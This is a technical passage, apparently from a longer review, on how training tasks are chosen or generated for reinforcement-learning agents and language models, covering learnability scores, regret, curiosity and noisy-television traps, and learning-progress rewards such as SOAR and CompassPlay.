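Rutherford and colleagues tested whether the exact shape of the curve matters or whether it is enough to exclude levels with success rates of 0 and 1. A score that excluded those levels and treated all others alike did worse than p(1 − p) but beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav, and PLR in XLand-Minigrid, so a good part of the benefit comes from the exclusion alone. Moving the peak to a success rate of 0.6 worked slightly better in JaxNav, while a peak at 0.99 worked poorly. A score that fell in a straight line as success rose, which approximates true regret, did as well as p(1 − p) in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid. A score that rose in a straight line did much worse in JaxNav but came closest to p(1 − p) in XLand-Minigrid. Only p(1 − p) did well in both environments, though no shape was best in both.

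SFL depends on attempts being fast to run. The simulator ran up to 25,000 environments in parallel, and in Minigrid a round of measuring took 2.2 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for training. Attempts are not this fast for a language model that writes a long solution each time. The score also requires each attempt to have a clear pass or fail result.

### Amendments in 2025 and 2026

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) extended learnability to tasks with graded scores. Its score multiplies the standard deviation of a level's returns by a bell curve centred on the average return over all stored levels, so levels with returns far from that average count for less. Since p(1 − p) is a variance, the obvious extension was the variance of the agent's returns, but this proved unreliable because in several environments the returns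 also varied widely on levels where the agent did very badly.

They also compared learnability with regret in a new method for choosing levels. In XLand-Minigrid, the method clearly beat earlier ones only when it used learnability. In Minigrid, where a program can calculate the best possible return, true regret produced by far the most robust agents. *No Regrets* had reported a tie, but this result suggests that regret may be the better score in the few environments where a developer can compute it.

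*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) builds on ACCEL and tries to improve the estimate of regret by adding two terms to positive value loss. The first is the error of a model that predicts what the agent will see next, on the reasoning that an agent also loses return when it misjudges how the environment works. The second, Co-Learnability, estimates how much training on one level makes others easier. It is the average drop in estimated difficulty, from one step to the next, across the levels being replayed. This is a rough measure because all the levels chosen at one step share the credit for the change in difficulty that follows.

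On 12 test mazes, agents trained with TRACED succeeded in 66% of attempts after 10,000 updates. ACCEL's agents succeeded in 54% after the same number of updates, and Robust PLR's in 65% after twice as many. In a smaller set of runs, the full TRACED method reached 70%, compared with 49% for plain ACCEL. Removing Co-Learnability lowered TRACED's rate to 65%, and removing the prediction error lowered it to 40%, so the prediction error accounts for most of the gain.

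Cho and colleagues then compared TRACED with SFL on JaxNav with several robots and found similar performance. A good enough regret estimate can evidently compete with learnability. But the comparison used three runs per method and about a fifth of the original training length, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, adopted p(1 − p) and used a language model to create levels. They tested the system in Craftax, a survival game in which the agent must gather materials, make tools and fight its way down through a series of floors. The language model receives an existing level and the agent's success rates, then writes code for a new level, for example one that removes a workbench the agent used to start with. A level can serve as a starting point only if the agent solves it at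 least half the time and solves each variant written so far less than a quarter of the time. Among these, the system favours levels with high learnability, and it uses the same score to choose old levels to replay.

Agents trained this way reached an average return of 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, and their success rate on the training levels stayed near 50%. Choosing the starting levels at random instead of by learnability lowered the average return only to 46.44, but it hurt performance much more on the hardest tasks, which depend on a long chain of earlier skills. Success against two late-game enemies fell from 14.7% to 0.6% for the gnome warrior and from 11.2% to 0.1% for the gnome archer.

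The 41.59 came from an agent trained on the ordinary game with no curriculum, so SFL, which was also in the comparison, did no better than training without one. SFL could choose only among random maps, whereas the language model could change starting equipment and rules. SFL also had fewer updates, because the attempts it used to measure levels counted towards the total. A good score for choosing levels is of limited use when the available levels don't include the intermediate steps an agent needs.

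Mitsides and colleagues also found that a success rate can be misleading when the solver isn't pursuing the task. Craftax gives small rewards for eating and collecting materials, and agents pursued these rewards instead of a level's goal, which made manageable levels look too hard. They fixed this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's current average return in the ordinary game.

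### Filtering problems for language models

Language-model developers apply the same idea to problems that people have written. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) had the model attempt each maths problem 16 times and trained on it only if the success rate fell within set limits, such as 20% to 80%. They kept drawing problems until they had a full batch of 16. This filter is stricter than *DAPO*'s, which removes only problems where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

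The paper supports the filter with a theorem about how far the model has to move. Training includes a penalty of strength β for departing from the starting model, and the best policy under that penalty is one that raises the odds of a correct answer by a factor of e^(1/β). Bae and colleagues state that the distance between the two policies, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which would be largest at a success rate of one half. Their own exact formula for the distance is

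log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

and it contradicts the bound. At p = 0.5 and β = 1 it gives 0.120, while the supposed minimum is 0.125. The bound is a good approximation when the penalty is strong. When the penalty is weak, the distance peaks at a success rate close to β. With β = 0.1, it is 6.7 for a problem with a success rate of 10% and 4.3 for one at 50%. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that problems of middling difficulty are best, and with a weak penalty the distance favours hard problems, much as regret does. The multiplier on the update is a sounder argument for the filter.

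The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Filtering with limits placed evenly around 50% raised the average over five maths tests by 4.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. It overtook unfiltered GRPO with less than half as many updates. The largest gains on single tests are less certain. The smaller model gained 10 points on AIME problems, but scores on that test moved in steps of about 3.3 points, which implies that it had about 30 problems and the model solved about three more.

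Measuring difficulty during training also has an advantage over measuring it beforehand, because success rates change as the solver learns and a selection made at the start goes out of date. When Bae and colleagues selected problems once, using the smaller model's success rates before reinforcement learning, the average score was 26.3, the same as with no selection. Using a stronger model's success rates gave 28.4.

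The main drawback is discarded work. The filter can reject a problem only after the model has made all 16 attempts, and the system must then generate attempts at a replacement. If 44% of groups are unanimous, as on Big-Math, filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many attempts when only those groups are replaced. Narrower limits would require even more. A count of training updates leaves out these extra attempts, although Bae and colleagues also report that total training time fell. They ran the extra attempts in parallel, which shortens the wait without reducing the computation. A strict filter also excludes problems that the model solves only occasionally, even though it may learn something new from a rare success.

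### From choosing tasks to rewarding their author

A self-play system can also use the solver's success rate, p, to train the proposer. Zhao and colleagues reward their proposer with 1 − p, except that a task earns nothing if all the solver's attempts fail or all succeed. They call this a learnability reward, but it differs from p(1 − p). The table compares it with two symmetrical alternatives when the solver makes eight attempts. R-Zero, another self-play system, uses a reward proportional to min(p, 1 − p), but its p measures agreement among the solver's answers instead of correctness.

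| Proposer's reward | 1 of 8 correct | 4 of 8 correct | 7 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p, but 0 at both ends | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.109 | 0.25 | 0.109 |
| min(p, 1 − p) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The formula in *Absolute Zero* gives the highest reward to the hardest task that the solver gets right at least once, although the paper describes tasks of "moderate difficulty" as earning the most. A task solved once in eight attempts earns seven times as much as one solved seven times, and 75% more than one solved half the time. Under either of the other two rewards, a task solved once earns the same as one solved seven times.

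This doesn't make the reward useless. It has almost the same shape as the straight-line score that matched p(1 − p) in JaxNav and struggled in XLand-Minigrid, and Zhao and colleagues' solver did improve. But the reward still favours tasks close to impossible, and it relies on a few attempts to tell the two apart. (Whether proposers learn to exploit rewards of this kind in long runs is the subject of a later section.)

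### The error in a measured success rate

If a solver's true success rate on a task is 5%, all eight of its attempts fail about two times out of three, and the proposer then gets no reward for a valid task. In the remaining third, the measured rate is at least 12.5%, so the task looks easier than it is. A task with a 95% success rate looks trivial just as often, because all eight attempts succeed.

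These errors change a proposer's average reward. With eight attempts, the expected value of Zhao and colleagues' reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)^8. PAIRED's estimate of regret gives the same expression when the two agents are equally good.

| True success rate | Chance of eight failures | Average reward, 1 − p with zero ends | Average reward, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.65 | 0.16 |
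| 50% | 0.4% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 75% | under 0.01% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 95% | under 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The average reward therefore peaks near a 26% success rate, as PAIRED's estimate does, so sampling error brings the reward closer to the moderate difficulty that the text describes. More accurate measurement removes this accidental benefit, moving the peak to about 17% with 16 attempts and about 6% with 64. For p(1 − p), the average is the true value multiplied by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of attempts, so the peak stays at 50% for any number of attempts.

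More attempts per task reduce the number of solvable tasks that look impossible, but slowly. For a task with a 5% success rate, it takes 59 attempts to bring the chance of seeing only failures below 5%.

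## Curiosity, unpredictable noise and learning progress

A coin flip gets the same learnability score as a useful task that the solver gets right half the time. Researchers ran into the same problem decades earlier, in work on agents that choose their own experiences rather than their own training tasks. That work produced the idea of rewarding learning progress, or how much the agent improves, instead of difficulty.

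These agents learn both a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and a controller, which chooses the actions. The controller earns an intrinsic reward, one the agent calculates for itself, for reaching situations that should help train the world model. Researchers call such a reward curiosity. The controller corresponds roughly to the proposer, and the world model to the solver.

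### Two proposals from 1991

In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), Jürgen Schmidhuber rewarded the controller based on the model's prediction error. The controller learns to bring about situations that the model predicts badly. As the model trains on those situations, its error and the controller's reward fall, so the controller moves on to something else. Schmidhuber called this boredom.

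The cycle works only if training can reduce the error. In the noisy-television problem, the agent's surroundings include a television that shows random images. Each image is unrelated to the one before, so the model's predictions stay bad however long it trains, and the controller can collect the reward forever by watching. Schmidhuber described this flaw, without the television example, in a second paper from the same year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*. He also noted that some patterns are quick to learn and others very slow, and that rewarding large errors does not lead the controller to start with the quick ones.

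His second proposal was to reward the reduction of error. One version works as follows.

1. The controller acts, the world model predicts the result, and the model trains on what actually happens.
2. Another network, the confidence module, learns to predict how large the world model's error will be in that situation. It learns slowly, so its estimate is close to an average over many visits.
3. The reward is the change in that estimate. It is positive if the expected error has fallen and negative if it has risen.

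The reward averages zero once the estimate stops changing, whether it settles at a high value in front of the television or at a low value in a situation the model has mastered.

Schmidhuber tested the method in a simulated world with 100 states, whose reactions to the agent were partly random and partly fixed. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the controller soon concentrated on the states where the model could still improve. Schmidhuber left the details to a technical report. He also argued that the principle applies to choosing training examples for any learning system. Researchers have since used learning progress to reward proposers, as the next section describes.

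A later overview, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, illustrates the idea with boxes. Every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains white noise. A controller rewarded for progress needs only to learn to open the next unopened red box. The overview also describes a system from 1997–2002, an early relative of today's self-play, in which two players compete to surprise or out-predict each other.

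Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan pursued learning progress in developmental robotics, which uses child development as a model for how robots might learn. On this view, infants lose interest both in what they already understand and in what they can't understand at all. In Oudeyer and Kaplan's 2007 work, as in Schmidhuber's second proposal, an experience is interesting if the prediction error falls over time. In one paper from that year, they looked for brain circuits that might support a learning progress signal.

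### Four visits to a coin and a pattern

Suppose an agent can visit either a coin or a simple pattern. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the model's best prediction for the coin is 0.5, and its error is 0.5 whichever side comes up. Its error on the pattern also starts at 0.5, but falls as the model learns the pattern.

| Visit | Coin's error | Pattern's error | Coin's error reduction | Pattern's error reduction |
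|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.45 |

If the reward is the error, the coin yields twice as much as the pattern over four visits, and ten times as much by the fourth visit. If the reward is the reduction in error, the coin yields nothing and the pattern yields 0.45. The pattern can then yield at most 0.05 more, so the controller will soon have to switch to something else.

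The two errors are identical on the first visit. They differ only on later visits, when one of them falls, so a method that measures the error only once can't tell them apart.

### Four sources of prediction error

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four reasons why a prediction may be wrong:

1. The model has trained on too few similar examples.
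2. The outcome is random.
3. The model lacks information it needs, or is too simple to represent the pattern.
4. Training fails to find the best prediction that the model is capable of making.

An agent should seek the first kind of error, because more experience removes it. The error in predicting the coin is of the second kind, irreducible randomness. The third kind can be just as persistent, so an agent can get stuck even in a world without randomness, for instance when it sees too little of its surroundings to predict what comes next.

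The agent, however, can observe only the total error. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, using a standard statistical formula that splits the expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. An agent should seek the variance, but noise and bias may make up almost all of a large total error.

### The television in the maze

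The noisy television began as a thought experiment, and Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built one in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They first trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. One version of their agent outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, although the score played no part in its training. The researchers saw no sign of the noisy-television problem in these games, so they designed an environment to produce it.

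The environment was a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn its view 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The only reward was 1, for reaching the goal. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. When Burda and colleagues added prediction error to the reward, the agents typically learned to reach the goal every time.

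They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed "drastically", which they show with learning curves rather than a single number. In some runs, the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training. The agent could therefore sometimes overcome the distraction, at least in a maze with a real reward.

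### Changing what the model has to predict

One remedy is to make the world model predict only what the agent can control. A separate network looks at two successive observations and infers which action the agent took between them. It has to keep the details that depend on the agent's actions, but it can drop others, such as the picture on a television that flickers by itself. The world model then predicts only the details this network keeps.

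This stops working once the agent has a remote control, because the picture then depends on its actions. Burda and colleagues used controllable features in one of the two kinds of agent that the television slowed. These features can also leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a natural example in Bank Heist, an Atari game in which the player drives through mazes and robs banks. Each time the car leaves a maze and returns, the banks reappear in random places. The car can also drop dynamite, and the agent can't predict when it will explode. An agent with controllable features and no reward except curiosity kept leaving and re-entering the maze while dropping dynamite. Its score rose, because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but the car covered less and less of the maze.

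Random network distillation (RND) replaces the prediction problem altogether. It uses two networks, both of which take an observation x as input. The target network, f, has random weights that never change. The predictor, g, trains to reproduce the target's output on every observation the agent meets, and the reward is the remaining error:

reward = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

The error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as the predictor trains on similar ones. The target always gives the same output for the same observation, so the prediction problem has no randomness. A developer can also choose a target simple enough for the predictor to represent, which removes the third source of error.

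RND worked well on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rewards so rare that most agents made little progress. An agent rewarded only for its own prediction error consistently found more than half of the rooms. When Burda and colleagues added the game's rewards, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

But RND measures how unfamiliar an observation is, not how much the world model could learn from it. A television with a few fixed images soon becomes familiar, but one that keeps producing new images doesn't. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with tiled photographs from a large collection. This trapped both RND agents and agents with controllable features.

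### Estimating the noise

Another approach keeps the original prediction problem and tries to subtract the part of the error that comes from randomness. The agents that Mavor-Parker and colleagues designed have a world model with two outputs, a prediction of the next observation and an estimate, σ², of how far the outcome will vary around it. For each pixel, training minimises

(squared error)/(2σ²) + (λ/2) log σ²

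A high σ² makes a large error cost less, but the second term makes a high σ² costly in itself. The model therefore does best to predict a large variation only where its errors are persistently large. The curiosity reward is the squared error minus ησ², averaged over the pixels. (The developer sets λ and η.)

In a simple test, models had to predict the next handwritten digit from the current one. A 0 was always followed by an identical image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary model kept giving higher rewards for the random pairs, while the noise-estimating model learned to reward both kinds equally. In grid worlds with four or six rooms, one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. Agents rewarded for plain prediction error then explored far fewer places, but the noise-estimating agents were almost unaffected.

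The noise-estimating agents also did best in Mario and Space Invaders when the random photographs were present. Without the photographs, RND and controllable features did better. In Bank Heist, adding the noise estimate to controllable features led the agent to cover more of the maze, though its score fell.

However, σ² may not measure only randomness. With λ = 1, the loss for a given prediction is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, whatever the cause of that error. If the model is slow to learn a difficult pattern, σ² can grow to match its errors, which removes the reward for studying the pattern. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not remove exactly the random part of the error, and that the estimates are less reliable in unfamiliar territory, where an exploring agent needs them.

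*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) avoids estimating the amount of noise. It starts from a dice game in which someone bets on a 6 and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but afterwards a player who knows the rules can infer that the die showed a number from 1 to 5, which explains the loss. A player who doesn't know the rules can't explain the result even afterwards and still has something to learn from further bets.

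Their agent does something similar. After each step, one network produces a hindsight variable, z, which should contain whatever was unpredictable about the outcome. Another network reconstructs the outcome from the previous state, the action and z, and the reward includes its error. But z could simply copy the outcome, which would make the reconstruction perfect and the reward zero everywhere, even where the agent has much to learn. Jarrett and colleagues therefore add a penalty when z carries information about the state and action, and this penalty is also part of the reward.

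Researchers added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, an existing agent that earns curiosity rewards for prediction error. They compared the two versions in a maze with four movable obstacles. Without noise, both got past all four. When the obstacles moved at random, the original agent rarely got beyond the first two, while the hindsight version and an RND agent explored the whole maze. In another test, random pixels covered the agent's view whenever it chose to do nothing. The original agent kept choosing to do nothing and RND also did badly, but the hindsight version performed as well as it had without noise.

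The evidence from Atari games is less consistent. In a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, the hindsight agent explored most of the rooms, while the original made almost no progress on curiosity alone. A wider comparison on ten hard games used only one run per method. Jarrett and colleagues also report much higher scores in Bank Heist and treat them as evidence of better exploration. But when Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested the same game, the trapped agent scored well and escaping the trap lowered the score, so Bank Heist scores are weak evidence either way. The theoretical guarantee that rewards for random events eventually vanish assumes that the networks can represent the true rules of the environment.

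Kim and Kim (2024), in *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, reward reconstruction error too, but add artificial noise to the reconstruction. They expect smoothly changing noise to suit environments where rewards are rare, and rapidly fluctuating noise to suit those with a noisy television. A developer would have to know in advance which kind of environment the agent will face.

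Another method is to train several world models and reward the agent where their predictions differ. On pure noise, well-trained models should all predict the same average, so the reward disappears. This multiplies the compute needed for training, and the models' predictions often converge too early.

### Measuring improvement from one observation

Measuring error reduction doesn't require an estimate of the noise, but doing it well takes a lot of computation. Schmidhuber points out that the old and new models must be tested on the same data, because otherwise an apparent improvement may only mean that the second test was easier. Ideally the data would be the agent's whole history, but that history grows with every step, and the practical systems he describes checked only parts of it. Burda and colleagues say they developed RND because such methods require so much computation.

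One shortcut for estimating learning progress is to measure the error on the latest observation, train on that observation, and measure the error on it again. This can reward the agent for fitting noise. Suppose the model predicts a 0.5 probability of heads, the coin lands heads, and one update moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards the outcome, to 0.6. The error on that flip falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the agent receives a reward of 0.1. But the model has learned nothing about the next flip, where its error will be 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, which averages 0.5, as before.

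Under this update rule, the reward is always a fifth of the error, so the shortcut again rewards error instead of improvement. The coin gives an average reward of 0.1 per visit indefinitely, while the reward for a learnable pattern falls from 0.1 to 0.08, then to 0.064. A test on many past flips, half of them heads, would have shown no improvement on the coin.

### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from the expensive version of the reward, which is the total fall in error, after each update, over everything the agent has observed so far. They show that most of the terms cancel. In the earlier example, the error on what the agent saw at its first visit to the pattern falls by 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 over the later visits. The total is 0.45, which is simply the first error minus the last. If future rewards count as much as immediate ones, each visit therefore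 contributes

error at the visit − error at the end of training

If we take 0.05 as the pattern's final error, the four visits are worth 0.45, 0.25, 0.1 and 0. Each visit to the coin is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

The final error is unknown during training, so the method estimates it with a second network, the critic. One step goes as follows.

1. The world model predicts the observation, and the agent records the error.
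2. The world model trains on the observation, and the agent measures the error again.
3. The critic trains to predict this second error from the agent's position.
4. The reward is the first error minus the critic's prediction, or zero if the difference is negative.

The critic only has to learn how hard an observation is to predict, which should be easier than predicting the observation itself. Its estimate can therefore become useful long before the world model finishes learning.

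Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a 30 × 30 grid in which each cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, every cell has a fixed pattern, closely related to its neighbours' patterns. In the right half, the pixels are random at every visit, so even a perfect model has an error of about 7.07. The agent starts on the random side of the border and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives the world model's final error on the learnable left half, averaged over five runs, and the share of time the agent spent there late in training.

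| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND, applied to the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step error reduction | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random exploration) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Critic with a separate estimate for each cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
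| Critic as a neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Critic replaced by the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

One-step error reduction did much better than raw prediction error but ended worse, on average, than random exploration. Bhaskara and Wang explain that a single observation gives a very noisy estimate of the final error. One update can produce a large apparent improvement in any cell, learnable or not. The agent's movements were therefore scattered, and it spent more time among the random cells than an agent with no reward did. Measuring the improvement on the observation the model has just trained on would add to the problem, as in the coin example.

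The critic averages over many observations, and the neural version also applies what it learns in one cell to others in the same row or column. With the neural critic, the world model's error fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 34,400 for one-step error reduction. The critic trains on errors measured just after an update, so its estimate of the noise should be slightly too low. This bias was small here, since the estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true value by step 400.

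The result isn't evidence against Schmidhuber's original design, because the version tested here compares two errors on a single observation, whereas he rewarded changes in a slowly learned estimate. In that respect, his confidence module resembles the critic. Random exploration was also an unusually strong baseline, because the grid has no obstacles and the agent starts next to the learnable half, so it often enters that half by chance.

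Time spent in the learnable half doesn't fully explain the ranking, either. The bonus for rarely visited cells kept the agent there longer than random exploration did, yet the final error was more than twice as large. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to time lost among random cells, but that can't be the whole reason, because the agent with a separate estimate for each cell had the second-lowest error of the practical methods while spending only 32% of its late training in the learnable half.

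The critic's task is also easy in this grid, because every random cell has the same noise level and the two kinds of cell occupy separate halves. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method in larger environments, where noise may vary by location and the critic would have much less data on each location.

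## The case for rewarding measured improvement

Two tasks with the same success rate can differ in how much they teach. Suppose a solver is being trained for calculus problems, and it succeeds 40% of the time on both a question about card games and an exercise on the chain rule. The two tasks have the same learnability score, and the same regret if a perfect solver would always succeed at both. But the chain rule exercise is more likely to help with calculus. Researchers who favour measured improvement would train one copy of the solver on each task, test both copies on calculus problems, and reward the proposer for each task according to how much that copy improved.

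In principle, this reward discourages every kind of bad task, because none of them should do much to raise the score on the test problems. In practice, training and testing take far more compute than counting successes, small gains are hard to measure, and somebody has to choose the test problems.

### Curricula that follow the score

Research on curiosity measured progress as a fall in prediction error. Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, measured it as a change in the solver's score. Their teacher algorithm chooses from a fixed list of tasks, and its reward for choosing a task is

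score on the task now − score when the solver last trained on it

The score stays flat on tasks that are far too hard and on tasks the solver has mastered, so the teacher concentrates on tasks where the score is rising. Training on a new task may also make the solver forget an old one, which lowers its score on the old task. The teacher therefore averages the recent changes in score for each task and chooses tasks by the absolute value of that average, which brings forgotten tasks back into the curriculum.

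In a Minecraft maze with up to four rooms, a solver trained only on the hardest version made no progress. The automatic curriculum did about as well as a hand-tuned one. It also beat the best manual curriculum for adding nine-digit numbers, but when the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, choosing tasks at random was competitive.

Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, extended the idea to obstacle tracks for a simulated walker. The solver never meets exactly the same track twice, so the teacher compares each result with the one from the most similar earlier track:

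absolute learning progress = |r_new − r_old|

With a short-legged walker, for which most tracks are impossible, solvers mastered 14.9% of the test tracks. They did significantly better than solvers trained on random tracks, but a handmade curriculum reached over 20%.

Portelas and colleagues object to rewarding intermediate difficulty because a solver may stay at an intermediate success rate on a goal it can't learn. Their own measure, the absolute difference between the results of two attempts, has a similar weakness. If each attempt scores 1 or 0 and the success rate stays at p, two attempts give different results with probability 2p(1 − p). The measure then averages twice the learnability score, p(1 − p), even though the solver has learned nothing. Matiisen and colleagues average the changes before taking the absolute value, so most of these fluctuations cancel.

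Later work found other weaknesses. *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023) notes that a small rise from a very low reward may not reflect a better policy. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) tested a version of the 2017 method on a series of grid-world tasks. Early in training, the agent spent 66% of its time on the two hardest tasks while still scoring 0 on an easier one. Later it spent 90% of its time on tasks it had already learned. The teacher can respond only after a score changes, and by then the solver may need a different task.

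These teachers only select existing tasks, whereas a language model can write new ones. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) trained the teacher itself by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the solver's relative improvement, but its curriculum still consisted of existing sub-tasks.

### SOAR

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on maths problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, failed in all 128 attempts. They used half of these as reference problems for the reward and the other half for the final test. The proposer and the solver started as copies of the same model. One round of the system, called SOAR, goes as follows.

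1. The proposer writes 256 questions with answers. Its prompt names broad topics, such as algebra and geometry, but contains none of the hard problems. A program splits the questions into four groups of 64.
2. For each group, four copies of the solver train on the questions for ten updates.
3. Every copy attempts 64 of the reference problems. The group's reward is the copies' average accuracy minus the accuracy of the solver before training.
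4. All 64 questions in the group receive this reward, and the proposer updates. The system then discards the copies.
5. If the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, a copy trained on the best group replaces the solver. Later questions must improve on this new baseline.

The system checks that each answer is in a readable format, but not that it is correct. A group of bad questions should fail to improve the solver.

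To evaluate a trained proposer, Sundaram and colleagues trained a fresh solver on 128 questions drawn from it and on the reference problems. They compared this proposer with one trained on almost the same reward as in *Absolute Zero*, which is 1 − p for any question solved at least once. The table gives the share of test problems that the solver got right at least once in 32 attempts. HARP and OlympiadBench, like MATH, are collections of competition problems.

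| Solver's training | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| With questions from a proposer rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| With questions from a proposer rewarded for improvement | 19.1% | 11.2% | 9.0% or 11.1% |
| With 6,750 MATH problems written by people | 22.0% | 16.2% | 13.1% |

The two OlympiadBench results come from a proposer with reference problems from MATH and another with reference problems from HARP. Only the HARP one did better than the proposer rewarded for difficulty, so the advantage of rewarding improvement didn't always carry over to a new collection. The solvers also remained weak. On MATH, a single attempt succeeded 1.6% of the time after training with the improvement reward, 1.0% with the difficulty reward, and 0.5% with hard problems alone.

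Part of the gap between the rewards comes from reliability. One of the three proposers rewarded for difficulty produced questions that led to little or no progress on any collection, while some of the others did very well. With only three, one failure has a large effect on the average. The proposers rewarded for difficulty also produced much less varied questions. In sets of 128 questions, the Vendi score was 10.8 for the difficulty reward, compared with 34.9 for the untrained model and 32.0 or 34.7 for the improvement reward. SOAR had no separate reward for variety.

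Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, rated only 36.5% of the improvement-trained proposers' answers as correct, compared with 55.5% for proposers trained on difficulty, so rewarding improvement doesn't guarantee correct answers. It rated slightly more of the improvement-trained proposers' questions as well posed (70.0% compared with 63.5%). In this setting, wrong answers evidently did less harm than a narrow range of questions, though the comparison doesn't vary the two separately.

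### The price of a direct measurement

Each round of SOAR requires 16 short training runs. A full search of up to 200 rounds ran on 32 high-end GPUs for about 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, to produce a few hundred useful questions for a small model.

Sundaram and colleagues also tried using more computation on the hard problems directly. With four times as many attempts per problem, the solver reached 12.4% on the MATH test, still well below SOAR. But SOAR had the advantage of more computation. An ordinary training run took about 96 GPU-hours, and even four times that amount is at most a quarter of the computation used in a SOAR search. Training for longer wasn't an easy alternative, since test performance eventually declined.

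The reward is also coarse. One more correct answer among the 64 reference problems raises accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while the threshold for replacing the solver is an average gain of 1 point. The system averages four training runs per group because it has to detect gains smaller than one correct answer. All 64 questions in a group also share one reward, so a useless question in a good group gets the same reward as the best one.

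### Estimating the gain from a gradient

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the trial training runs with an estimate for each task. The estimate starts from a reference loss, L_ref(θ), where θ is the solver's parameters. This loss falls as the solver assigns higher probability to the correct solutions to a set of reference problems. The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way.

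Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a proposed task, calculated from a verified solution. A training step of size η changes the parameters from θ to θ − ηg. The value of the task is the resulting fall in the reference loss:

U = L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg)

Over a short step, the loss is close to a straight line whose slope is the reference gradient, g_ref. This gives

L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ L_ref(θ) − η⟨g, g_ref⟩

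and therefore

U ≈ η⟨g, g_ref⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds the results. A positive value means that a small step on the task also lowers the reference loss. The calculation doesn't actually change the solver, and one reference gradient can serve every task in a round. (*Automatic Curriculum Learning with Gradient Reward Signals*, from 2023, had already tried using a solver's gradients to reward a teacher that chose its starting positions.)

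The inner product equals the lengths of the two gradients multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. A proposer could therefore raise its reward by finding tasks with long gradients, even if they don't point in a better direction. *CompassPlay* divides by both lengths and uses only the cosine:

reward = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

An example with two parameters shows the difference. Suppose the reference gradient is (1, 0).

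| Task | Gradient | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| E | (3, 4) | 3 | 0.6 |
| F | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| G | (0.01, 0) | 0.01 | 1 |

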